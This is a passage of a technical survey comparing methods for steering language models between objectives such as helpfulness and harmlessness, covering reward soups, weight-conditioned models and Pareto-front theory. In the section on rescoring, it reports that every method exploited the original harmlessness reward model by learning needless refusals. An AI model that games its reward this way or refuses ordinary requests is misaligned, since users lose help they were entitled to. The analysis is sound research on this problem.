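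MO-ODPO's front dominated those of the first soup, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning. It didn't dominate the second soup, which had the widest front and the highest score on each objective. But the second soup's trade-offs were worse, because each expert did poorly on the objective it wasn't trained for. This suggests that mixing reaches better extremes than conditioning but produces worse trade-offs between them. Gupta and colleagues didn't include separately trained models, so we don't know how far either method falls short of them.

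Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 pairs of responses at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, in both directions. A method won a comparison only if it was better on one objective and no worse on the other. MO-ODPO won 3 to 15% more often than the competing methods, with the smallest margin over the other prompt-conditioned model.

Over three passes through the summarization data, Rewards-in-Context spread its front early and then stopped improving. MO-ODPO scored higher after the first pass, but its front was narrow and widened as training continued. A short training run could therefore make a weight-conditioned model look less steerable than it would become with more training.

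### Why fronts collapse

The main failure of conditioned models is a collapsed front, where different weights lead to nearly the same responses. One cause is the choice of weights during training. Several methods draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α determines whether the draws favor extreme or balanced weights.

| α, for two objectives | Draws with both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 | Draws with one weight above 0.9 |
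|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 41% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.2% |

No single setting of α works for every pair of objectives. On dialogue, Gupta and colleagues found that a low α made the model either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. On summaries, a high α clustered the whole front around one point. Lee and colleagues tried all three settings in the table and found that an α of 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness, where the front collapsed.

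A possible explanation is that refusing is all-or-nothing. Training mostly at extreme weights teaches the model when to refuse, while training near the middle rewards partial answers. Weights near the middle also give a weaker training signal. In the answer-or-refuse example, the two responses' weighted rewards differ by 1.9 on average when α is 0.5, but by only 0.7 when α is 5. The weaker signal may not be enough for objectives that the model can't easily tell apart.

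Averaging over the weights adds to the problem, because the average can improve while results for rare weights get worse. Suppose 10% of the sampled weights fall in a region that is hard to serve. A change that lowers the weighted reward by 0.2 in that region and raises it by 0.2 everywhere else improves the average by 0.16, so training favors it, even though the worst-served users become worse off.

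Rewards on different scales can also cause a collapse. Suppose one response scores 5 points higher on helpfulness than another and 0.5 points lower on harmlessness. The first response has the higher weighted reward whenever helpfulness gets more than 9% of the weight, so training favors it at almost every setting. If the differences were 1 point each, the preferred response would change at 50%. MO-ODPO therefore rescales each reward to roughly 0 to 1 before applying the weights.

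Karouzos and Aletras instead standardize each reward within a group of eight responses to the same prompt. On helpfulness and harmlessness, this raised LambdaMix's hypervolume for all four base models (from 0.8481 to 0.8735 for Qwen3.5-9B). But it helped only two of the four on math problems with formatting instructions, and neither of the two models they tested on rewriting comments.

Standardizing can distort rewards that already share a scale. Suppose four of the eight responses solve a math problem, and seven follow both instructions while the eighth follows only one. Before standardizing, a correct answer adds 1 point and a missed instruction subtracts 0.5. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation raises these amounts to 1.9 and 2.8. The second grows more because nearly all the responses follow both instructions, so that reward's standard deviation is small. At equal weights, the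 update would then favor a wrong answer that follows both instructions over a correct one that misses an instruction.

The base model can also be an obstacle, because training can only reinforce differences that appear in the generated responses. If the model always writes similar responses to a prompt, or one response is better on both objectives, the preferred response is the same at every weighting. Lee and colleagues think this is why the front stayed collapsed when they reimplemented MO-ODPO, even after they rescaled the rewards and tried several values of α. Extra passes through the data moved the front outward slightly but did not spread it.

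A front can also be short because the objectives themselves allow little trade-off. With one pair of summary scorers, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, but separately trained models also spread out only slightly. Comparing a conditioned model that has a short front with separately trained models shows whether it missed available trade-offs.

### Moving training toward the worst-served weights

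Lee and colleagues designed MAESTRO, published in October 2026, to avoid choosing the distribution of weights in advance. It starts with the distribution's parameter α set to 1 for every objective. In each round, it draws eight sets of weights, generates a response under each, and checks how the weighted scores vary with the weights. It then adjusts the distribution to favor weights whose responses scored poorly, and trains on 64 new prompts with weights drawn from it.

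Each objective has its own α, so sampling can shift toward the weights where responses score poorly. If scores are low when helpfulness has a high weight, helpfulness's α rises and high helpfulness weights are drawn more often. If scores are low at both extremes, both α values fall and more draws land near the extremes, while low scores in the middle raise both values and draw more weights from there. Each update multiplies α by an exponential factor, which keeps it positive, and limits on α keep the distribution from settling on a single point.

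For these adjustments, MAESTRO replaces each response's raw reward with a smoothed measure of how many other responses in the batch scored lower, so that rewards with large values don't dominate. It uses this measure only to choose the weights, and still trains the model on the weighted raw rewards. Rescaling each reward by its known range worked about as well, so the main benefit of ranking is that the developer doesn't need to know the range.

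MAESTRO's front matched or beat those of all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. The improvement was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness, and much larger for humor and helpfulness, where the fixed distributions had left gaps. A finer search over fixed distributions might narrow the difference.

Even a perfect model can have a lower weighted score at equal weights than at the extremes, because a compromise between conflicting objectives scores below the best result on either one. The steered model in the earlier comparison of measures showed such a dip, scoring 5 at each extreme but 3.5 at equal weights. MAESTRO may therefore direct training to balances with little room for improvement. Targeting the balances where the model is furthest below the best attainable score would avoid this, but estimating that gap would require separately trained models, which the method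 is meant to replace.

### Training adapters in the blends that users will request

LambdaMix, from November 2026, uses the same set of weights to blend the adapters that generate the responses and to set how much each reward counts in the update. With all the weight on helpfulness, only the helpfulness adapter generates and learns, and only the helpfulness reward counts. At equal weights, both adapters learn from responses they produced together.

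To test whether both uses are necessary, Karouzos and Aletras trained three controls on Qwen3.5-9B with the same architecture, starting parameters and training budget. During training, one control kept the blend at equal shares, another kept the reward weights equal, and the third did both. The table gives the results for helpfulness and harmlessness across eleven settings of the blend after training.

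| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend and reward weights (LambdaMix) | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Blend only | 0.8144 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

When only the blend varies, every blend trains toward the same equal balance, so training doesn't push the adapters to behave differently. When only the reward weights vary, both adapters always contribute equally, and each update pushes them in the same direction apart from differences in their random starting parameters. The full method ties the first adapter to helpfulness, and without that tie the spans shrink by more than 90%. On the math task, hypervolume fell from 0.810 to 0.662 when only the blend varied and to 0.632 when only the reward weights did.

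Covering a range of balances seems to have slightly lowered LambdaMix's quality in the middle. At equal weights, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores averaged 7.04, while the hypervolume and spans of the control that varied neither imply an average of at least 7.16. These are single training runs, so chance could explain the difference, but it fits the expectation that a model trained for one balance does slightly better at that balance than a model trained for many.

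LambdaMix also trains at fewer balances than its description might suggest. It cycles through four sets of weights: all on one objective, all on the other, equal weights, and one random draw. Each set starts at equal weights and moves toward its target, but the two extreme sets put more than 90% on one objective after about 18 of the 500 updates. For most of the run, three quarters of the updates therefore use either equal weights or weights at or near the extremes. A request for 70% helpfulness still relies on interpolation, although between adapters that have also trained together at equal weights.

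The weights control average scores more reliably than individual responses. When Karouzos and Aletras asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the model with all the weight on harmlessness declined and offered ethical strategies. At equal weights, it explained how sellers use scarcity and warned against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it described misleading "original" prices. Helpfulness scores rose across the three responses, from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, but the harmlessness score was lowest at equal weights, at 5.8, compared with 10.6 for the first response and 7.8 for the third.

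## What comparisons under one protocol found

Most results come from papers that tested a new method against one or two others. Three studies compared more methods while keeping the base models, prompts and scorers the same. Each study included a method its researchers had invented, which did best in most of their tests, but they may have tuned it more carefully than the others. The comparisons among the other methods are therefore more informative than the size of its lead.

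### Soups, prediction mixing and target scores

Xie and colleagues compared Bone Soups with Rewarded Soups, MOD and Rewards-in-Context, using LLaMA-2-7B. They tested how well each method balanced helpfulness with either harmlessness or humor in a chat assistant, and faithfulness with general quality in Reddit summaries. The table gives hypervolumes over eleven settings, and these values are comparable only within a column.

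| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humor | Faithfulness and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

Mixing predictions and mixing parameters gave nearly equal results. MOD, which mixes predictions, had a slightly higher preference-weighted score on two of the three objective pairs and a slightly lower one on the third, helpfulness and humor. Prediction mixing has the better theoretical guarantee, but that made little practical difference here. Changing the experts, as Bone Soups does, affected the results much more than changing how they were combined.

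Rewards-in-Context did worst in chat but best on summaries. Its summaries could be much more faithful than the other methods' summaries, but they scored lower for quality. This fits the earlier explanation that the reinforcement learning methods start from a model that has already become less faithful. Rewards-in-Context was also harder to steer. Xie and colleagues compared pairs of settings and counted how often both scores were in the order that the weights called for. This was true of 80 to 85% of pairs for Rewards-in-Context and 100% for MOD and Bone Soups.

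The main comparison with separately trained models used T5-large for question answering. On the three pairs of objectives, the separately trained models had hypervolumes of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16, compared with 0.28, 0.82 and 0.17 for Rewarded Soups and 0.35, 0.86 and 0.20 for Bone Soups. The separately trained models had only two or three non-dominated points, so their hypervolumes understate how well they cover the trade-offs.

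Their preference-weighted scores look even worse, at 0.15 for factuality and relevance against 0.77 for Rewarded Soups. But 0.15 can't be an average over these models, because every model on the plot scores roughly 0.3 or more on both objectives, and a weighted average can't be below the lower of the two scores. The number would make sense if Xie and colleagues added up the scores of two models and divided by eleven, the number of settings for the other methods. Dividing by two gives about 0.8, close to the soups' scores. The plots are more reliable, and they show Bone Soups close to separate training on factuality and relevance and ahead of it on the other two pairs. With all three objectives, separate training dominated Rewarded Soups, and Bone Soups dominated both.

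The advantage of training on blended rewards was robust in question answering. Bone Soups beat Rewarded Soups with each of three random seeds. Xie and colleagues also trained models on eight other randomly chosen sets of blends, and Rewarded Soups ranked last of the twelve methods on every pair.

Xie and colleagues also tested separate training on LLaMA-2-7B, using MODPO at five settings. Bone Soups had a higher hypervolume than MODPO for helpfulness and harmlessness (1.16 vs. 0.93) and for summaries (1.12 vs. 0.65). They suspect that the reward models gave similar scores to the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset, which left MODPO little to learn from. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by generating new responses. The result may therefore be due more to a poor match between MODPO and the data than to a weakness of separate training.

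### Soups and conditioned models over five seeds

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues compared their conditioned model, MAESTRO, with two kinds of soup and two other conditioned models, all using LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives averages over five random seeds. The first three columns are hypervolumes, and the last two show the lowest and highest weighted scores on the grid for harmlessness and helpfulness. The highest score is the lowest score plus the reported gap.

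| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humor and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness | Worst-served setting | Best-served setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 1.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 2.19 |

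The first two columns come from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. MAESTRO's lead there is several times the variation between seeds. MAESTRO also had a better front than Bone Soups at all three learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried, so a lucky choice of learning rate doesn't explain the lead.

Separately trained models appear only in the plots, where Lee and colleagues judge that MAESTRO matches or exceeds them. In the last column of the table, however, Rewarded Soups scores 2.33 at its best setting, while MAESTRO never scores above 1.92. The soup therefore beats MAESTRO by 0.4 or more in at least one setting. That setting is almost certainly at one end of the grid, because compromises between conflicting objectives usually score lower. At the ends of the grid, a Rewarded Soup is a separately trained model, so MAESTRO probably falls well short of separate training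 for users who care about only one of the objectives. The same calculation for humor and helpfulness gives a shortfall of at least 0.16.

MAESTRO's advantage must then come mainly from the compromises between objectives. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared soups with their own conditioned model. Conditioning seems to produce somewhat worse results at the extremes but better balances between them.

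The KL penalty may explain part of the shortfall, since the same coefficient can restrict a conditioned model more than a single-objective expert. MAESTRO's fronts improved when Lee and colleagues lowered the coefficient and raised the target for total drift. Their training software adjusts the penalty to keep drift near the target, so raising the target from 3 to 6 or 9 may have mattered more than lowering the starting coefficient. A test that changed only one of them would show which mattered more.

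### Mixing and separate training on newer models

Karouzos and Aletras published the largest of the three studies in November 2026. They compared LambdaMix with 16 alternatives, using three Qwen models and Olmo 3 7B. The first task balanced helpfulness with harmlessness. The second combined grade-school math problems with two instructions about format, length or wording. In the third, the model rewrote comments to hide clues about one of the commenter's personal attributes, such as age, while keeping as much of the original wording as possible.

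The comparison included two sets of five separately trained models for each task and base model. One set was trained with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. The other was trained with GDPO, a variant that standardizes each reward before weighting it. The table gives hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task and base model | Untuned model | LambdaMix | Prompt conditioning | Linear parameter mixing | Separate, GRPO | Separate, GDPO |
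|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 0.620 | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.756 | 0.739 |
| Safety, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.685 | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.741 |
| Safety, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.697 | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Safety, Olmo 3 7B | 0.367 | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.624 | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Math, Qwen3-4B | 0.490 | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.593 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.466 | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.685 | 0.695 | 0.675 |
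| Math, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.479 | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Math, Olmo 3 7B | 0.117 | 0.529 | 0.404 | 0.414 | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.342 | 0.386 | 0.332 | 0.419 | 0.426 | 0.415 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.341 | 0.446 | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.441 | 0.422 |

LambdaMix led in nine of the ten rows. The exception was rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B, where it led only in a version without standardized rewards, at 0.438. Hierarchical experts, which trains routers to combine existing adapters, did better than LambdaMix on both Olmo tasks, scoring 0.784 on safety and 0.558 on math.

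Comparing linear mixing with the GDPO set best shows what mixing loses. Karouzos and Aletras say that they mixed the two GDPO models that were each trained with all the weight on one objective, so the two columns should differ only in how they reach the balances in between. In the three safety tests on Qwen models and the four math tests, mixing achieved between 89% and 105% of the GDPO set's improvement over the untuned model. Its lowest results were on math, at 89% with Olmo and 90% with Qwen3.6-27B. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the mixtures covered eleven settings and the separate models only five. Each model was also trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

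The remaining three rows are less reliable because they fail a consistency check. A linear mixture is identical to one expert at one end and to the other expert at the other end, so if its scores move steadily between them, their range must equal the gap between the experts' scores. On the Olmo safety task, the mixture's scores moved steadily and spanned 2.95 points of helpfulness, but the five GDPO models, which should include both experts, spanned only 0.53. Either the mixture used different experts or one of the results is wrong, so its apparent lead over separate training, 0.624 to 0.463, isn't evidence that mixing beats training.

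The rewriting results have a similar problem. With Qwen3.6-27B, linear mixing scored 0.360, against 0.441 and 0.422 for the separate sets, which would be the clearest failure of mixing in the study if the results passed the check. The GDPO models' privacy score, the share of rewrites that hide the attribute from an evaluator, changed steadily by 0.108 across the five settings. The mixture should span at least that much but spans only 0.054, a difference of 6 of the 111 test comments. The Qwen3.5-9B rewriting results also fail the check, by a smaller margin. On the math task, the mismatches are no larger than about one percentage point, which small numerical differences could explain.

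### Why the rankings change between studies

Prompt conditioning beat linear mixing on safety with all three Qwen models but lost on all four math tests. The choice of measure doesn't explain this split, because it also appears in preference-weighted scores. On Qwen3.5-9B, prompt conditioning scored 0.878 on safety and 0.726 on math, while linear mixing scored 0.857 and 0.784.

Prompt conditioning seems to have taught the model little on the math task. Its hypervolume on Qwen3.5-9B rose only from 0.466 to 0.522, and its accuracy varied by less than 3 percentage points across the settings, compared with 26 points for mixing. One possible reason is that the prompt requires the model to follow both formatting instructions, but then gives weights that may mean ignoring them. The safety prompts contain no such requirement. Linear mixing avoids the conflict because its weights don't appear in the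 prompt.

Other rankings changed when researchers tested someone else's method. Yang and colleagues, who developed Rewards-in-Context, found that it beat both Rewarded Soups and separate training on helpfulness and harmlessness. Later studies by Xie and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues found that it did much worse than Rewarded Soups, although all three studies used LLaMA-2-7B and similar reward models.

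Zhong and colleagues reported that Panacea had a large lead over Rewarded Soups with reinforcement learning, but Lee and colleagues found that it trailed Rewarded Soups by 12% on harmlessness and helpfulness. On the Qwen3.5-9B safety task, Karouzos and Aletras found that Panacea scored 0.691, compared with 0.743 for linear mixing and 0.685 for the untuned model. The last two teams had to adapt Panacea to their own training software, and it may depend on settings that they didn't reproduce. But a developer who chose Panacea for its original results would have had the same difficulty.

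Even Bone Soups' recommended setting didn't work in the chat task of Lee and colleagues. Xie and colleagues had found in short trial runs on question answering that 0.6 was the best value of β, the share of the main reward in each blend, for all three pairs. In the chat task, the front collapsed at 0.6, so Lee and colleagues used 0.7.

These studies don't support a general ranking of mixing and conditioning. LambdaMix and Panacea both put the preference weights into adapters, but one did much better than linear mixing and the other did worse. Neither of the two 2026 studies tested MOD or any other method that mixes the predictions of separately trained experts. Karouzos and Aletras did test PRISM, which combines predictions but trains its parts together. Comparing MOD with the newest conditioned models would therefore require new experiments.

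### When separate training is not an upper bound

A separate model trained perfectly for one weighting of the objectives would achieve the best possible value of its training goal. In all three studies, some separately trained models fell short of this, for different reasons.

In the question-answering experiment, training stopped early if the model drifted too far from the reference model. Xie and colleagues found that training on factuality alone made the model drift quickly, so the run ended sooner than when training on a blend of rewards. The blended runs were more stable and produced models with higher factuality, though factuality was only part of their reward. Xie and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models can offset the errors in each. A model trained for one objective may therefore not be the best one available for it.

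The separate models in the LambdaMix study probably needed more training. One sign comes from task arithmetic, a form of parameter mixing in which the proportions need not sum to one. Karouzos and Aletras tried 25 combinations, including one that adds both experts' changes at full strength. On the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B, a single combination was at least as good as the other 24 on both objectives. Its hypervolume was 0.760, higher than that of either set of five separate models. The best combination was probably the one with both experts at full strength. If so, moving further from the untuned model improved both scores, and the separate models' training stopped before they reached a trade-off between the objectives.

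The LambdaMix control that varied neither the adapter mixture nor the reward weights supports the same conclusion, because it is effectively a model trained separately for equal weights. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores averaged at least 7.16, compared with 6.39 for the GDPO model trained for the same balance on the same number of responses. The control had no preference conditioning, so conditioning can't explain this difference. The control accounts for about 60% of LambdaMix's hypervolume lead over the GDPO set.

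The adapters' starting values may be responsible. LambdaMix starts half of each adapter's parameters at random values between about −0.35 and 0.35. In networks of this width, a common default for such adapters uses values roughly twenty times smaller. Larger starting values make each update change the model more, which matters in a run of only 500 updates. Karouzos and Aletras don't report the starting values for the separate models, so this is a guess. Training those models with LambdaMix's starting values, or for longer, would be an easy test.

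Matching the number of updates is not enough to make separate training a reliable standard. Researchers would also need to train each model until its weighted score stops rising, repeat the runs with several seeds, and compare models at the same measured drift. Until they do, the best score any method has reached at a given setting and drift is a better estimate of what is attainable there than the separately trained model's score.

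This also limits what the near-ties between mixing and separate training show. If the experts and the separate models are all undertrained, they are still close to their common starting point, where averaging parameters works best. Longer training would improve the separate models but might also move the experts further apart, and the LambdaMix study doesn't show whether mixing would still nearly match separate training.

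### Rescoring with other reward models

Rankings can also depend on which reward model scores the responses. When Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had used in training, MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the reinforcement learning methods.

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to its training, which teaches the model to reproduce specific scores from specific reward models. A response that gets 1.5 from one scorer may get a very different score from another. But the other methods maximized scores from the same reward models, so they could have exploited those models' flaws too. The test suggests they did so less, at least as far as the new scorers can detect.

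The new scorers did show that every method had exploited the original harmlessness scorer, which rewarded needless refusals such as the one about yogurt. On HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes harmful and innocent requests, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both objectives after rescoring. Part of the apparent trade-off between helpfulness and safety was therefore a trade-off between answering and refusing for no reason. BeaverTails avoids this problem because refusing is usually the right response to its prompts, and Lee and colleagues consider it the cleaner test.

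This also affects the chat results for Bone Soups. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on HH-RLHF with what appear to be the same reward models. Those models predicted the human choice in only 74% of comparisons for harmlessness and 73% for helpfulness. A wider front on these scores could partly reflect more needless refusals.

As a different check on question answering, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4, but no human judges, grade responses for factuality and relevance. Bone Soups beat Rewarded Soups across the weightings they tested, consistent with the reward models' scores. The math results of Karouzos and Aletras are the least likely to be affected by scoring errors, since a program checks each answer against the correct one and tests whether the response followed the instructions.

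### Objectives that barely conflict

Summary quality and faithfulness are a poor test of steering because they hardly trade off against each other. Lee and colleagues measured a rank correlation of only −0.19 between the two scores, compared with −0.65 for harmlessness and helpfulness.

In the summarization test, many of MAESTRO's settings were dominated by others. Its hypervolume (1.48) was effectively tied with that of Bone Soups (1.47), since they differed by much less than the variation between seeds. With a different quality scorer, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, but as noted earlier, separately trained models hardly spread out either.

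The measures can rank methods very differently on such pairs. With the original quality scorer, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods (0.79) but the highest average preference-weighted score (0.67). Its scores ranged from 2.52 at its best preference weights to −0.62 at its worst, so very good results at some weights offset poor results at others in the average.

Rewarded Soups scored only 0.92 in hypervolume, although averaging the experts should be easiest when their objectives don't conflict strongly. A method can do badly even without a strong conflict, because its models produce worse summaries in general. When objectives barely conflict, a single model trained on both rewards may serve nearly every user as well as a steerable one.

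## When a weighted sum misses part of the front

The methods compared so far all train on weighted sums of rewards, except those that request target scores, such as Rewards-in-Context. A classic objection to weighted sums is that some Pareto-optimal solutions can't be found with any choice of weights. If this holds for language models, separately trained models also miss part of the front, and a mixture could match them at every setting without covering all the trade-offs.

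### Points that no weights select

Suppose a model can respond to a borderline request in three ways. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a partial answer scores 0.4 on both. Neither the full answer nor the refusal dominates the partial answer, because each scores 0 on one objective.

If helpfulness has weight w, the full answer has a weighted reward of w and the refusal has 1 − w. The larger of these is always at least 0.5. The partial answer has 0.4 at every weighting, so it never has the highest weighted reward, which makes it an unsupported point.

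On a plot, the partial answer lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outward across the plot, at an angle set by the weights, and choosing the last attainable point it touches, which is never inside a dent.

Users whose preferences are a weighted sum lose nothing here, since they always prefer the full answer or the refusal. Other users might want the compromise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine owner with three possible sites. Two each contain a different mineral, and the third contains smaller amounts of both. The owner may choose the third to partly satisfy clients with different interests, even if no weighted sum favors it.

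The usual measures also differ in whether such points improve the result. Adding the partial answer to the other two can't raise the best weighted score at any setting, but it raises hypervolume from 3 to 3.16, measured from (−1, −1).

### Randomizing fills the dent

A model that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both objectives, which dominates the partial answer's 0.4. Other proportions reach every other point on the line between the full answer and the refusal, so the dent in the front disappears once the model can randomize.

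The same argument works for any two models, a and b. If a system uses model a with probability λ and model b otherwise, its average scores are

λJ_a + (1 − λ)J_b

where J_a and J_b are the two models' average scores. The whole line between any two attainable points is therefore attainable, which means that the set of attainable averages is convex. A convex set has no dents, and each of its Pareto-optimal points maximizes some weighted sum.

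In principle, a single language model can do this without an external coin flip. It needs these next-token probabilities:

p(next) = [ λP_a p_a(next) + (1 − λ)P_b p_b(next) ] / [ λP_a + (1 − λ)P_b ]

Here P_a and P_b are the probabilities that each model would have written the text so far. In the example, the random choice happens when the model starts either an answer or a refusal. After that, it is clear from the text which one is being written, and the formula matches the model that writes that kind of response.

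This reply is older than language model alignment. The 2014 survey credits Vamplew and colleagues (2009) with filling dents in the front by choosing at random among deterministic policies, which always act the same way in the same situation. The survey concludes that the full Pareto front matters only when policies must be deterministic and users' preferences aren't a weighted sum. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) also says supported solutions are enough when policies can randomize.

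Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the attainable averages form a convex set when policies can randomize. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that this set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Strictly positive weights are therefore enough to reach every Pareto-optimal point. On a curved front, reaching an end point might require a zero weight, which can also select dominated points. The polytope proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions. A language model with a length limit satisfies this because its vocabulary and the number of possible texts are finite.

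The KL penalty doesn't reintroduce non-convex parts of the front. If two models each have a KL divergence of at most C from the reference model, so does any random mixture of them. The set of attainable average scores is therefore convex for every C.

### Where the objection survives

The reply fails if the model has to be deterministic. In the submarine task, the algorithm that used a weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions, because it learned fixed routes and the front bends inward. A submarine that chose randomly between those two routes could have beaten the other eight on average. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built fronts that bend inward into a set of city-planning tasks, tested policies deterministically, and used a different rule for combining rewards to approximate the difficult fronts. Randomizing can also be unacceptable in itself. The survey gives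 the example of flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment.

Greedy decoding makes a language model deterministic, but the model can still mix behaviors across prompts. If it fully answers one prompt and refuses another just like it, it averages 0.5 on both objectives. In general, two neighboring supported points have the same weighted sum for some choice of weights. If the model can choose its response to each prompt separately, it can move from one point to the other by changing one response at a time. With n prompts, each change moves the average by at most 1/n of the range of scores on that prompt. With the 1,354 test prompts that Karouzos and Aletras used, any dent in the front would be less than 0.1% of that range deep.

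Real networks share parameters across prompts, so they may not be able to represent every mixture. Suppose a network has a single parameter, t. It always refuses at t = −1, gives the partial answer at t = 0, and gives the full answer at t = 1. In between, it randomizes only between neighboring responses. This network can't mix full answers with refusals, so its front still has the dent. Lee and colleagues note that a weighted sum covers the whole front if the available models include all mixtures of one another, but call this "an idealization for any single parameterization". We don't know how far large language models fall short of this ideal. They can easily randomize between answering and refusing, but reproducing the mixture of two models on every prompt is harder.

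A developer who has stored several models can avoid this limit by choosing one at random for each request. According to the survey, the models should be neighbors on the front. In the earlier example with models A (2.0, 0.5), B (1.4, 1.4) and D (0.3, 1.9), choosing equally often between A and D, which are not neighbors, gives average scores of (1.15, 1.2), worse than B on both objectives.

Randomizing also doesn't help users who want each response to be balanced. Suppose a user judges a response by the lower of its two scores. Full answers and refusals are each worth 0 to this user, so any random mixture of them is also worth 0, while the partial answer is worth 0.4. An even mixture looks better, at 0.5, only if the scores are averaged before taking the lower one. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* studies preferences like this user's, which are applied to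 each outcome before averaging. For these users the dent in the front remains, and a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness will miss the response they want.

If the user instead judges a whole conversation by the lower of its two total scores, the best next response depends on the scores so far. The survey gives an example in which the next response can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the conversation has earned (3, 3) so far, the balanced response is better because it brings the lower total to 7 instead of 3. If it has earned (5, 0), the one-sided response is better because it brings the lower total to 5 instead of 4. A model that serves this user therefore has to keep track of both totals.

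### Have researchers found a dent in a language model's front?

Some recent papers present dents in the front as an established problem for language models. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that fixed weights provably fail on non-convex fronts, and proposes changing the weights during training. It supports the claim about fixed weights by citing the 2014 survey and the practical guide, but both say that randomizing removes the problem.

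They also argue that the mapping from a language model's parameters to its scores is highly non-convex. This can make training difficult, but it doesn't imply that the front has a dent. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) explain that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is generally non-convex in the policy's probabilities. The problem becomes convex when restated in terms of how often the policy encounters each situation and takes each action there.

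In their main experiments, Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They used three training algorithms to compare their main method with three fixed weightings. The table gives the results for GRPO, averaged over the non-dominated checkpoints.

| Weights during training | Accuracy | Response length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
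| Changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, more on accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, more on conciseness and clarity | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |

Changing the weights worked at least as well as fixing them on every measure, but this isn't evidence of a dent in the front. A model that dominates another also has a higher weighted sum at any positive weighting, including the one the other model was trained on. The fixed-weight runs therefore seem not to have maximized the weighted sums they were trained on. A model in a dent isn't dominated, but at every weighting some other model has a higher weighted sum.

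The researchers' other explanation fits the results better. They found that the model quickly learned to be concise but kept needing more training to improve its accuracy. Their method reduced the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and moved most of the difference to accuracy. When objectives are learned at different speeds, there is good reason to change the weights during training, whatever the shape of the front.

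They also tested a version that keeps the weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a factor that increases when training extends the front. Because the balance between the objectives stays the same, any gains can't come from reaching points that a weighted sum misses.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also states that weighted sums miss non-convex regions, but supports this with a citation rather than a measured front. Its stronger argument, which applies even when the front is convex, is that a weighted sum lets enough of one quality make up for a lack of another, and some priorities may not work that way. For example, a user might not accept a safety violation for any gain in helpfulness. Randomizing doesn't answer this objection, because the objection is to treating the qualities as exchangeable.

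To show that the front has a dent, researchers would need fully trained models at many weightings, plus another model that none of these dominates but that lies below the line between two of them. They would also need to repeat the runs, because undertraining or noise can make a straight front look dented. The comparison with three fixed weightings doesn't meet this standard.

### Ties on a flat stretch

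Randomizing between the full answer and the refusal replaces the dent with a straight line, but a weighted sum can't select a particular mixture on that line. With equal weights, both responses and every mixture of them have the same weighted reward, 0.5. With any other weights, one of the two pure responses is best. A developer who trains at eleven weight settings without a KL penalty should therefore get five models that always answer, five that always refuse, and one, trained at equal weights, that could be anything in between.

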